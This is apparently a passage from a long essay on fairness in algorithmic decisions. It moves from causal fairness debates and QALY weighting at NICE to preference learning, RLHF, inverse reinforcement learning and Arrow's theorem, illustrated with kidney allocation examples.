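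Enforcing a statistical fairness criterion can also harm patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) discusses screening for diabetes, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. To miss the same share of diabetes cases among Asian and White patients, doctors could screen Asian patients only above 2.5% and White patients above 0.9%. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White patients would have a test they would be better off without.

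When money is short, the choice is less clear. In a simulation by the same team, a city has $10,000 to pay for rides to court. People who miss their hearings risk arrest. As in Boston, Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The policy that gets the most people to court prevents 730 missed hearings, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides prevents 710. An equal split means 20 more people miss their hearings, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say there is no single correct choice between the two policies.

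### Which Greg is Jamal's counterpart?

Counterfactual criteria compare a person with a counterpart of another sex or race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that this comparison is mistaken for race. To change only a person's race, an analyst has to reduce race to signs such as skin colour. But if race is a social category, made up of practices and meanings that affect a person's whole life, there is no otherwise identical person of another race. Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", which both describes and judges, like Putnam's "cruel". If so, a causal test alone could not detect discrimination, because we would also need a view about what makes it wrong.

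The philosopher Lily Hu works through an example in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019). Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and he applies for a job. To find out whether the employer treats him fairly, we have to ask how it would treat a white counterpart, Greg. There are several candidates:

- a Greg at the same school with the same 3.7;
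- a Greg at the same school with 3.9, if we add the average gap between Black and white students there;
- a Greg at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, if we add the national gap.

An employer who interviews only applicants with at least 3.8 would treat Jamal like the first Greg and worse than the other two. Each adjustment is based on a real statistic, so we cannot tell from the facts which Greg to use. Hu concludes that our moral judgements shape our causal diagrams, not the other way around. She adds that when an analyst marks certain paths as unfair, we will say she marked the right ones if we like the results and tell her to mark others if we don't. Hu therefore questions what the causal reasoning contributes.

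The causal diagram does more than Hu allows. Many people who heard about the gap at Berkeley assumed that the departments were turning women away, and changed their minds when they learned where women had applied. They did not learn this from their moral views. They still needed a moral view to see why it mattered, and Hu is right that the diagram did not supply one. But people often test a principle against particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, and the principle can still be useful.

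In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu argues that two diagrams can imply different amounts of discrimination even when the analysts who drew them agree about causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that race lowers Black workers' wages by $5 an hour, and that $3 of this is due to a labour market that keeps them in worse-paid kinds of work. One analyst draws a single arrow from race to wages and reports a direct effect of $5. Another adds position in the labour market as a separate variable and reports a direct effect of $2. Both know about the segregated market, but if discrimination is the direct effect of race, the second analyst has decided that the market's treatment of Black workers is not part of it.

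Experiments require similar decisions. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The study matched the applicants on the information in their résumés, but not on their favourite colours or their pets. Hu agrees that the result is evidence of discrimination, but she argues that the design rests on a moral view that applicants with equal résumés deserve equal treatment and that a difference in favourite colour would not excuse treating them differently.

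### Making the disagreement visible

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend causal models against Kohler-Hausmann's objection in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that nobody can change a person's race without changing what makes it up, and they compare race to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card because the card is crimson, and also because it is red. We cannot turn the card from red to blue without changing its shade, but we can still say that its redness caused the pecking, as long as every shade of red has the same effect. The claims about crimson and red belong to two causal models, and the model with red is a simplified version of the one with crimson.

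An analyst can treat race in the same way. A detailed model lists the facts that make up a person's race, which may include ancestry, appearance, name and social position. A simpler model has a single variable for race. Race caused an employer's refusal if changing these facts enough to change the person's race would also have changed the decision. The method works well only if different changes of this sort have similar effects. If changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé has a much larger effect than changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, race has no single effect, and the analyst has to decide how to combine the different effects.

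This seems a good answer to the worry that race cannot appear in a causal model at all, but it does not tell us which Greg to choose. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that analysts still have to make normative judgements about which comparisons matter, but say their framework makes those judgements explicit enough for others to challenge.

Their best example is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay was sex discrimination. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both claims about the employer could be true. The justices disagreed about whether to hold constant the sex of the people he was attracted to or his sexual orientation. A causal model can show exactly where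 the two comparisons differ, and even Hu grants that drawing a diagram might help public debate.

Disputes about a diagram can also be about facts, and Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Humility* against confusing these with disputes about values. Analysts may not know whether an unmeasured factor influences two of their variables, or which way an arrow should point. Better data can sometimes settle such questions, but it cannot settle whether a path is acceptable once everyone agrees that it exists.

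To show how large the factual uncertainty can be, the team applied three standard methods for inferring causal diagrams to the same data on American incomes. The first found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. The second also found the direct arrow from sex, but no path from race. The third left the direction of most arrows undetermined, and of the four personal characteristics of interest, only marital status had a definite path to salary. The team does not claim that the three diagrams are equally credible. But an auditor who used only the second method might have announced that race does not affect pay, when she knew only that one method had found no such path in data that leave out inherited wealth and past discrimination.

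Zanna and colleagues propose that analysts attach a "Causal Card" to any claim about fairness. The card would record the assumptions and omissions behind the claim, whether the finding holds under other plausible assumptions, and what the institution did as a result. Nobody has yet tested whether officials would read such cards or act differently because of them.

A card for the invented college could at least separate the factual question of why women apply to the humanities from the value judgement about whether the college may let those choices determine who gets in. Surveys or changes in school teaching might help to answer the factual question. The card should name whoever made the value judgement.

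## Can quality of life be measured without deciding what a good life is?

To share out a good fairly, people need some idea of how much it would help each person. The surgeon's table measured this in years of life, so it counted a year in constant pain the same as a year in good health. Health economists correct for this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, uses QALYs to compare treatments as different as migraine pills and cancer drugs. If the weights recorded only facts about health, a computer could make these comparisons without anyone deciding what makes a life go well.

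### How a health state gets its weight

NICE prefers to start with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the original 1990 version offers three possible answers in each area and the 2009 version offers five. Five answers in five areas give 3,125 possible health states.

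Researchers weight these states by interviewing members of the public, using a method called time trade-off. The interviewer describes a state and asks the person to choose between ten years in it and a shorter time in full health. If she is indifferent between ten years in the state and seven in full health, the state's weight is seven divided by ten, or 0.7.

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, did this with a representative sample of 1,200 British and Northern Irish adults. Each person valued 10 of the 102 states covered in the interviews. A statistical model then estimated how much each level of each problem lowers the score, which gave weights for the roughly 3,000 other states. Researchers call the complete list of weights a value set.

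Averaging hides disagreement between respondents. Suppose one person would give up five of the ten years to avoid a state and another would give up only one. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.9, and the average is 0.7, which matches neither person's judgement. Some respondents also consider other parts of their lives even though the task is hypothetical, as Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021) note in *Time trade-off with someone to live for*. A mother who refuses to give up any years because she wants to see her children grow up will push the weight towards 1, however bad she thinks the pain would be.

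### Ben's wheelchair

The surgeon has one kidney, which would give Ana 8 more years of life and Ben 10. Suppose, ignoring the burden of dialysis, that Ana would be in full health and that Ben uses a wheelchair, a condition scored at 0.7 in the value set. Ben's 10 years are then worth 7 QALYs, instead of the 10 they would be worth if he had no disability. A surgeon who maximises QALYs therefore gives the kidney to Ana, who gains 8, although Ben would gain more years and his disability has nothing to do with his kidneys.

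Critics call this double jeopardy, because Ben's disability first makes his life harder and then counts against saving it. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. He imagines two groups of ten patients and enough money to treat only one. The first group has one disabled member and the second has five. Treatment adds 20 years for a patient without a disability and 15 for a patient with one, and each year lived with a disability counts as 0.8 QALYs. The first group would gain 192 QALYs and the second 160.

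If every year counted fully, the totals would be 195 and 175. So 20 of the 32 QALYs separating the groups come from shorter lives, and the other 12 come from the weight. Nielsen argues that counting the 20 is easier to justify than counting the 12. He draws on the philosopher Frances Kamm's argument that a person whose best possible life is at 0.5 may reasonably want it as much as she would want a life at 1. A sceptic can reply that a long life matters only because of what it contains, so it makes no sense to count the length and ignore the quality.

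NICE does not choose between patients like Ana and Ben. Nielsen acknowledges that analysts usually compare two treatments for the same condition, using averages for the whole patient group, and that an approved treatment is usually offered to everyone who needs it. The objection still applies to the principle of maximising QALYs, and it can apply in practice when a drug treats a condition that mainly affects disabled people.

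American lawmakers took the objection seriously. *From QALYs to Equal Value Life Years* (Martin and Neumann, 2025) describes how the Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using measures that put a lower value on extending a disabled person's life. Congress applied similar language to Medicare's drug price negotiations in 2022. Because of such bans, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, has reported the equal value life year (evLY) alongside the QALY since 2019. The evLY gives an added year of life the same value whatever the patient's disability or illness (ICER, *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY*). Ben gains 10 evLYs and Ana gains 8, so by this measure Ben gets the kidney.

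This repair creates another problem, because equal value life years ignore differences in quality of life during the years a treatment adds. Suppose two drugs each add five years of life, but patients on the first spend those years in bed, at a weight of 0.3, while patients on the second are active, at a weight of 0.9. The first drug adds 1.5 QALYs and the second adds 4.5, yet they score the same in equal value life years. Martin and Neumann list this among the measure's shortcomings. Few other researchers have adopted the measure. Martin and Neumann found 60 American studies since 2020 that mentioned it, compared with 3,568 that mentioned QALYs.

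Some critics think the repair doesn't go far enough, because analysts still use EQ-5D weights for improvements that do not extend life. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* points to the question about "usual activities". A person whose illness has kept her at home for years may truthfully answer that she has no problem with her usual activities, and a drug that let her go out again would then seem to do little for her.

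### Worse than dead, and other judgements

Somebody had to choose those five areas of life to ask about. The EQ-5D has no question about friendship, dignity or being a burden to others. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* adds that researchers developed most questionnaires of this kind for Western countries, so the areas they cover may not be the ones that matter most elsewhere.

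Researchers have to decide more about the bottom of the scale than about the top. Many people say they would rather die than live in certain states, which therefore need weights below zero. In the British interviews of the 1990s, people compared dying at once with ten years split between the bad state and full health. Someone who needed nine years of full health to make up for one year in the state gave it a weight of −9, because the year at −9 and the nine years at 1 cancel out. A few such answers would have outweighed everyone else's, so the researchers rescaled them, turning −9 into −0.9. The newer interviews put ten years of full health before ten years in the bad state. A person who thinks this whole sequence is only as good as five years of full health gives the state a weight of −0.5. Researchers cannot tell from the interviewees' answers which formula is right.

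*Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) presents a value set for England in which 5.1% of health states are worse than dead, compared with over a third in the set from the 1990s. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, give the lowest possible scores as −0.594 for the 1990s set, −0.285 for the English set and −0.567 for the new British set. They also found that, in the same survey of adults living in private households, 0.7% of people scored below zero with the English set and 1.2% with the new British one. Taken literally, a score below zero means that keeping the person alive reduces the total of QALYs, though some of these people would presumably disagree that their state is worse than being dead.

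A plain QALY counts a year the same whether the patient is 5, 35 or 85. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures healthy years lost around the world, at first gave more weight to years in early adulthood than to years in infancy or old age, but later dropped this weighting. The British economist Alan Williams argued that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings" of healthy life, which would favour patients who have not yet had theirs.

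NICE has no weight for age, but its extra weight for severity can favour younger patients. Committees multiply the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 if patients would otherwise lose at least 12 future QALYs, and by 1.7 if they would lose at least 18. Treatments can also qualify if patients would lose a very large proportion of their future QALYs. Suppose a disease would make a 30-year-old lose 20 of the 40 QALYs she could expect, and a 75-year-old lose 4 of his 8. Both would lose half, but only the 30-year-old's treatment would get a multiplier, in her case 1.7. The multiplier, like a social welfare function, determines whose gains count for more.

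### Asking patients or asking the public

NICE requires weights from a representative sample of the public, most of whom have never been in the states they are asked to imagine. Patients often value these states differently. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), in *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, pooled 40 comparisons from 30 studies and found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between patients and the public, which is modest. Peeters reports in *Summary & General Discussion*, a chapter of the thesis that followed, that the public gave the lower values. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of the same width, about 58% of patients would rate a state higher than the average member of the public does.

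Evidence is mixed on whether patients and the public value health states differently. One meta-analysis found no significant differences (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*). The disagreement may arise partly because researchers have asked patients to value both imaginary states and their own. According to *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia Health States*, an earlier meta-analysis found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to imaginary states, although patients gave lower values than the public in time trade-off interviews. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own state, so living in a state seems to affect the values more than being a patient does.

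One likely reason is that people adapt. *Adaptation and illness severity* cites research in which people with disabilities reported being about as happy as other people, and suggests that healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt. When asked to imagine using a wheelchair, they may think of the terrible first month and overlook the next 20 years.

Whether to trust the patients' ratings depends on how they adapted. Ben may have learned to get around his city, changed to a job he likes better and made friends he would not otherwise have met. His high rating would then be good evidence that his life is going well, and healthy people who rate it lower would be making a factual mistake. But people also adapt by denying how much they have lost, or by ceasing to want things they cannot have. *Whom should we ask*, a review of the arguments on both sides, quotes the philosopher Jonathan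 Wolff on the "happy slave", who prefers slavery to freedom but still has interests that slavery damages. Most disabled people are nothing like the happy slave, and it would be insulting to assume otherwise. The example shows only that a sincere high rating is not always enough to establish that a person's life is going well.

Using patients' ratings would not always help disabled people. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and the people who have it give it 0.85. Saving one of them for ten years is worth 6 QALYs by the public's weight and 8.5 by the patients'. Curing the condition for ten years is worth 4 QALYs by the public's weight but only 1.5 by the patients'. An agency that switched to patients' ratings would do more to keep disabled people alive and less to treat their disabilities. Anyone who wants the higher figure in both cases needs to justify using different raters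 for different decisions.

People often defend the public's weights by saying that taxpayers fund the health service and any of them may need it. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but it does not show that taxpayers know what life in a wheelchair is like.

### Two lives and four verdicts

The dispute about adaptation stems from a much older one about well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the first, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On the second, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the third, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

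The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a different standard for public policy, the capability approach, based on what people are really able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten more. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and control over one's surroundings. Sen has declined to fix a list and would leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

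Two invented women, Rosa and Vera, are equally healthy physically. Rosa's family kept her out of school, and she may not travel or take a job without her husband's permission. She has never wanted to do either, and she is cheerful and fond of her neighbours. Vera is a historian who could have done many other things. She has made important discoveries, but she is anxious most of the time and has failed to write the book she cares about most.

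| Account | What counts | Whose life goes better |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How the life feels | Rosa's |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Rosa's |
| Objective list | Knowledge, achievement, friendship | Vera's, if her discoveries outweigh Rosa's friendships |
| Capabilities | What one is free to do and be | Vera's |

The EQ-5D would score Rosa higher, because the women would give the same answers about their bodies and Vera would report more anxiety. Small changes to the story alter some verdicts. If Rosa would have wanted an education had she known what it was like, a desire theorist who counts informed wishes may favour Vera. If Rosa had gone to university and could leave whenever she liked, but had chosen the same quiet life, the capability approach would no longer give a clear reason to rank her below Vera, though an objective list that counts achievements still might.

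More facts about Rosa's moods and wishes would not settle which row of the table to use, and more facts would not settle how to judge adaptation either. If pleasure is all that matters, a patient who has come to feel cheerful is doing well, whether she got there through new skills or through giving up, but on the capability approach how she got there matters a great deal.

The time trade-off comes closest to the second account, since it measures what people would prefer. Using preferences as the measure of a good life means siding against the other accounts, although economists sometimes present it as neutral because they record preferences without judging them. The questionnaire also counts only preferences about five aspects of health.

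Sen used disability to criticise the method of adding up well-being. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he imagined a disabled man who gets half as much well-being from any income as somebody else does. A planner who maximises total well-being will give him less money, although he is already worse off. On the capability approach he has a claim to more, because he needs a wheelchair, ramps and perhaps a helper to have the freedom that others already have. This fits many people's sense of justice better than the QALY does, but the capability approach still needs weights. A team led by the health economist Joanna Coast developed the ICECAP questionnaires to measure capabilities. The adult version covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The developers still had to select those five, and they asked members of the public how much each should count.

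A health service can make some decisions without settling all of this. Severe pain is bad on all of these accounts. If a cheap drug relieves it and has no side effects, people who disagree about Rosa and Vera can all agree to pay for it. The disagreements matter when two treatments do different kinds of good and there is money for only one.

### The same drugs under new weights

NICE's recent switch to new weights shows how much can depend on them. Its old value set came from interviews in the 1990s, and it has used the new one since 27 August 2026. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) estimated the effect by putting the new weights into the economic models behind 39 earlier NICE decisions, leaving the costs and the drugs' other effects unchanged. Among 17 decisions about cancer drugs, the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12.0%.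 Among 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, it rose by a median of 58.8%.

The new weights are mostly higher than the old ones, especially for bad states, so they lie closer together. Suppose the weight for an illness rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when untreated and from 0.8 to 0.83 when treated. A drug that adds two years of life in the untreated state used to yield 1.2 QALYs and now yields 1.4. A drug that gives patients five years in the treated state instead of the untreated one used to yield 1 QALY and now yields 0.65. If the second drug costs an extra £30,000 per patient, the price of a QALY rises from £30,000 to about £46,000. Biz and colleagues also found that some pairs of states swap ranks, so moving from one to the other would count as an improvement under one set of weights and a deterioration under the other.

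NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* attributes the change to people being less willing than before to give up years of life to avoid poor health, although the questionnaire and interview methods are also different. The change may not reflect what people want the NHS to do. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, points out that the interviews ask people about their own health. When researchers ask instead how the health service should treat people at the end of life, many favour improving the quality of patients' remaining time over extending it. A value set that helps life-extending cancer drugs may therefore conflict with the same public's priorities for the health service.

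NICE says that the new value set will let it estimate health benefits "more accurately". The set can be a more accurate record of what British adults say now, after 30 years of changes in the population and in medicine, but it cannot be closer to the true value of a year with ulcerative colitis in the way that a new thermometer can be closer to the true temperature. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn against reading differences between value sets as differences in accuracy against an external standard.

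A QALY total also does not show how much to pay for each QALY. In April 2026 NICE's usual limit rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* explains that the government announced the increase as part of a trade agreement with the United States, and asks whether the new figures were based on any evidence. NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year. It can accept £100,000–£300,000 per QALY for treatments for ultra-rare diseases, because they are hard to develop and test.

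### Why a disputable number may still be better

Without QALYs, the health service would still have to choose between treating migraine and treating cancer, but committee members would use unstated weights that patients could not examine. The American hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need did harm partly because so few people knew what it was predicting. ICER argues that rejecting cost-effectiveness would let drug companies charge whatever they like, which would reduce access to care, including for disabled people, but it also says cost-effectiveness should never be the only factor.

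NICE's history gives this defence some support. After independent reviewers criticised the interviews and the statistical model behind the English value set, NICE refused to use it and recommended a new study, although Cheng and colleagues note that the criticisms remain contested. Before adopting the replacement, NICE published estimates of which patients might lose from the change, including people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, and asked for comments. A committee that relied on its general impression of each disease could not have produced such a list, and might not have noticed that its priorities had changed.

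Publishing a number does not guarantee that the people it affects can change it. NICE went ahead despite the expected losses, judging that companies could offset many of them with small price cuts and that patients' access was unlikely to suffer much. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association, warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that patients could lose access to some medicines. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but they also have the staff to recalculate 71 appraisals, as the association did, and few patient groups could do the same.

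NICE plans to train its committees to recognise the groups who may lose out, and it allows them to accept other measures when there is evidence that the EQ-5D is not appropriate. To use that freedom well, a committee has to notice when the questionnaire omits something important to patients, and it will probably need to hear this from them.

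## Can a machine learn people's values from their choices?

Health economists get the weights in a QALY from people's choices between imaginary lives. *Preference learning* applies this idea more widely, estimating what people value from the choices they make or the comparisons they report. It offers the strongest technical reply to the argument that machines cannot choose ends. Even if no fact about kidneys settles whether Ana or Ben should get one, there are facts about what surgeons, patients and citizens value, and a machine can learn them. A program could then get its ranking of outcomes from data, so nobody would have to write one by hand.

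### From comparisons to numbers

Researchers often start with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. It gives every option i a number uᵢ for how much people value it. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers i to j is then:

P(i preferred to j) = 1/(1 + exp(uⱼ − uᵢ))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as i's lead grows.

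Suppose 80 people in 100 would give the kidney to Ben rather than Ana, and 60 in 100 would give it to Ana rather than a third patient, Cleo. Ben's lead over Ana is the logarithm of the odds, log(80/20), or about 1.4. Ana's lead over Cleo is log(60/40), or about 0.4. If we set Cleo's number at 0, Ana's is 0.4 and Ben's is 1.8. The model predicts that 86 people in 100 would choose Ben over Cleo, although nobody has compared them. If researchers then asked people to choose between Ben and Cleo, and only 70 in 100 chose Ben, no three numbers would fit all the answers exactly, and the computer would calculate the three that fit best.

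To cover patients who were not in the survey, researchers usually define u as a weighted sum of features, such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list. The estimated weights imply how many years of waiting count as much as one year of life gained. Developers train language models in a similar way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

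*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers people's values from their behaviour instead of from survey answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward for each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse method starts from what a person does and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour the best available, or close to it. If a driver slows down near schools but hurries on empty roads, the program may infer that she cares more about keeping people safe than about saving time. It can then apply these priorities to roads she has never driven, which it could not do by copying her movements. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success in guiding self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

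People make mistakes, so the program has to allow for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common assumption, that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its value). A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

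### Eight patients and 289 respondents

Some kidney patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and a computer searches for the best set of swaps because there are too many combinations for people to check. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to build the public's moral judgements into this search.

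The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, which features an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and which it ought not to. Eighty named age as relevant, though the instructions had used age as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came up in 53 responses, and general health in 44. Only 18 mentioned dependants, so the researchers kept the three most common features.

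A further 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model turned their answers into scores.

| Age | Alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 0.070 |
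| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Each score is exp(u), scaled so that the top patient has 1. The second patient's score is 0.236, so the model predicts that a respondent will choose the first patient over the second with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%. This does not mean that saving the first is four times as important, because the gap between the two patients' scores would be enormous even if everyone preferred the first only slightly.

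Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first found the largest possible number of transplants. If several sets of swaps achieved that number, it picked the one whose patients had the highest total score. It would never give up two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient. The respondents had not compared groups of different sizes, so the team thought it would be wrong to use their answers to choose between such groups.

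In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all the change was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference, so the order of the scores mattered much more than their exact values. The team presents the work as a proof of concept and does not recommend using these scores for real patients.

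The study shows that a program can learn a moral ranking and act on it. It is less clear whether each respondent had a settled ranking to learn. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People hardly ever changed their answers in easy cases, but they did so about 10–18% of the time in controversial ones. In one controversial case, the first patient would gain 10 years and had waited five, while the second would gain 20 and had waited three. The answers split 53% to 47%, and people departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time.

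Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar choices. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss, and four changed their minds during the interview. A more flexible model could handle the thresholds, but evenly split choices are harder to interpret. Someone who picks Ana half the time may think that Ana and Ben have equal claims, or may be unable to rank them. The model would give Ana and Ben equal numbers in both cases.

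### The same conduct with opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is very general. They imagine a computer that already knows what a person would do in every situation. It tries to divide her behaviour into what she wants and how she gets from wanting to acting, including any mistakes she makes on the way. Take a surgeon who always gives the kidney to whoever would gain the most years. At least four accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

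- She wants to save as many years as possible and reasons well.
- She wants to save as few years as possible and reasons so badly that she always does the opposite.
- She wants nothing and would act this way whatever her goals were.
- She wants to perform each of these actions for its own sake.

The second account fits because reversing the signs of both β and the values in the formula leaves their product unchanged, and so every probability stays the same. Watching the surgeon for longer would not help us tell the four accounts apart, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

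When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The second account is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two are among the simplest of all. A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to include all her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. (This part of the case is an argument rather than a proof.)

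Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the computer needs "normative assumptions" about what reasonable people are like, and they call this an instance of Hume's problem. The comparison is inexact, because the surgeon's wants are facts about her psychology, not claims about what anyone ought to do. People successfully interpret each other every day by assuming that others mostly know how to get what they want, and programmers can build in the same assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest refining it to say that people make good use of limited time and attention, so that the program gives more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

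We can reject the murderous surgeon explanation without a theorem, but ordinary cases can be harder. Suppose a patient often skips dialysis. He may value his free afternoons more than the years he is losing, or he may dread the needle and regret every session he misses. A program would leave him alone under the first explanation and send reminders under the second. It could ask him, but if he says he wants to live as long as possible, it must rely on either his words or his conduct. Choosing between them is partly a judgement about which of his wishes should count, so it is normative in the ordinary sense.

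Even if people reason well, their behaviour usually fits several sets of rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that researchers need stronger assumptions to single one out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions one such assumption, that researchers already know a way of behaving whose average reward is zero in every situation.

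Choices also reflect beliefs. Freedman's respondents may have passed over the patients with skin cancer only because they thought those patients would die sooner.

### Three board members and no winner

A kidney policy has to reflect more than one person's values. Suppose a program has perfectly learned the rankings of three hospital board members.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
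|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Second member | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| Third member | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

The board prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Ana, each by two votes to one, so whoever gets the kidney, a majority would have preferred to give it to someone else.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. In its usual modern form, it says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

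- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always become the group's.

Bradley-Terry scores for a whole group do not meet the second condition. If everyone compares every pair, as in Freedman's survey, the scores produce the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that RLHF amounts to the same rule.

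Suppose three members of a five-person board rank the patients Ana, Ben, Cleo, and the other two rank them Ben, Cleo, Ana. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, Ben gets 7 points, Ana 6 and Cleo 2, so Ben gets the kidney. If Cleo then leaves the list, Ana beats Ben by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either of them.

A developer who pools people's answers may choose a voting rule without realising it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function". In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern and Micha (2026) survey when training methods provably violate properties people want from a voting rule.

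A board can make decisions despite Arrow's theorem by giving up the condition it minds losing least, or it can avoid the theorem by using more information than rankings. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it respects their unanimous preferences, and if the group and its members all meet certain standards of rational choice and share the same beliefs about the facts. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, and two people's choices don't show whether one cares more than the other, so somebody has to decide how to compare their utilities.

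Somebody also has to decide whom to ask. Freedman's respondents were 37 years old on average, and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 0.07. Seventy-year-olds might have answered differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to give more weight to the people a decision affects most, who often know more about the harm it could do.

### Wanting something and having reason to want it

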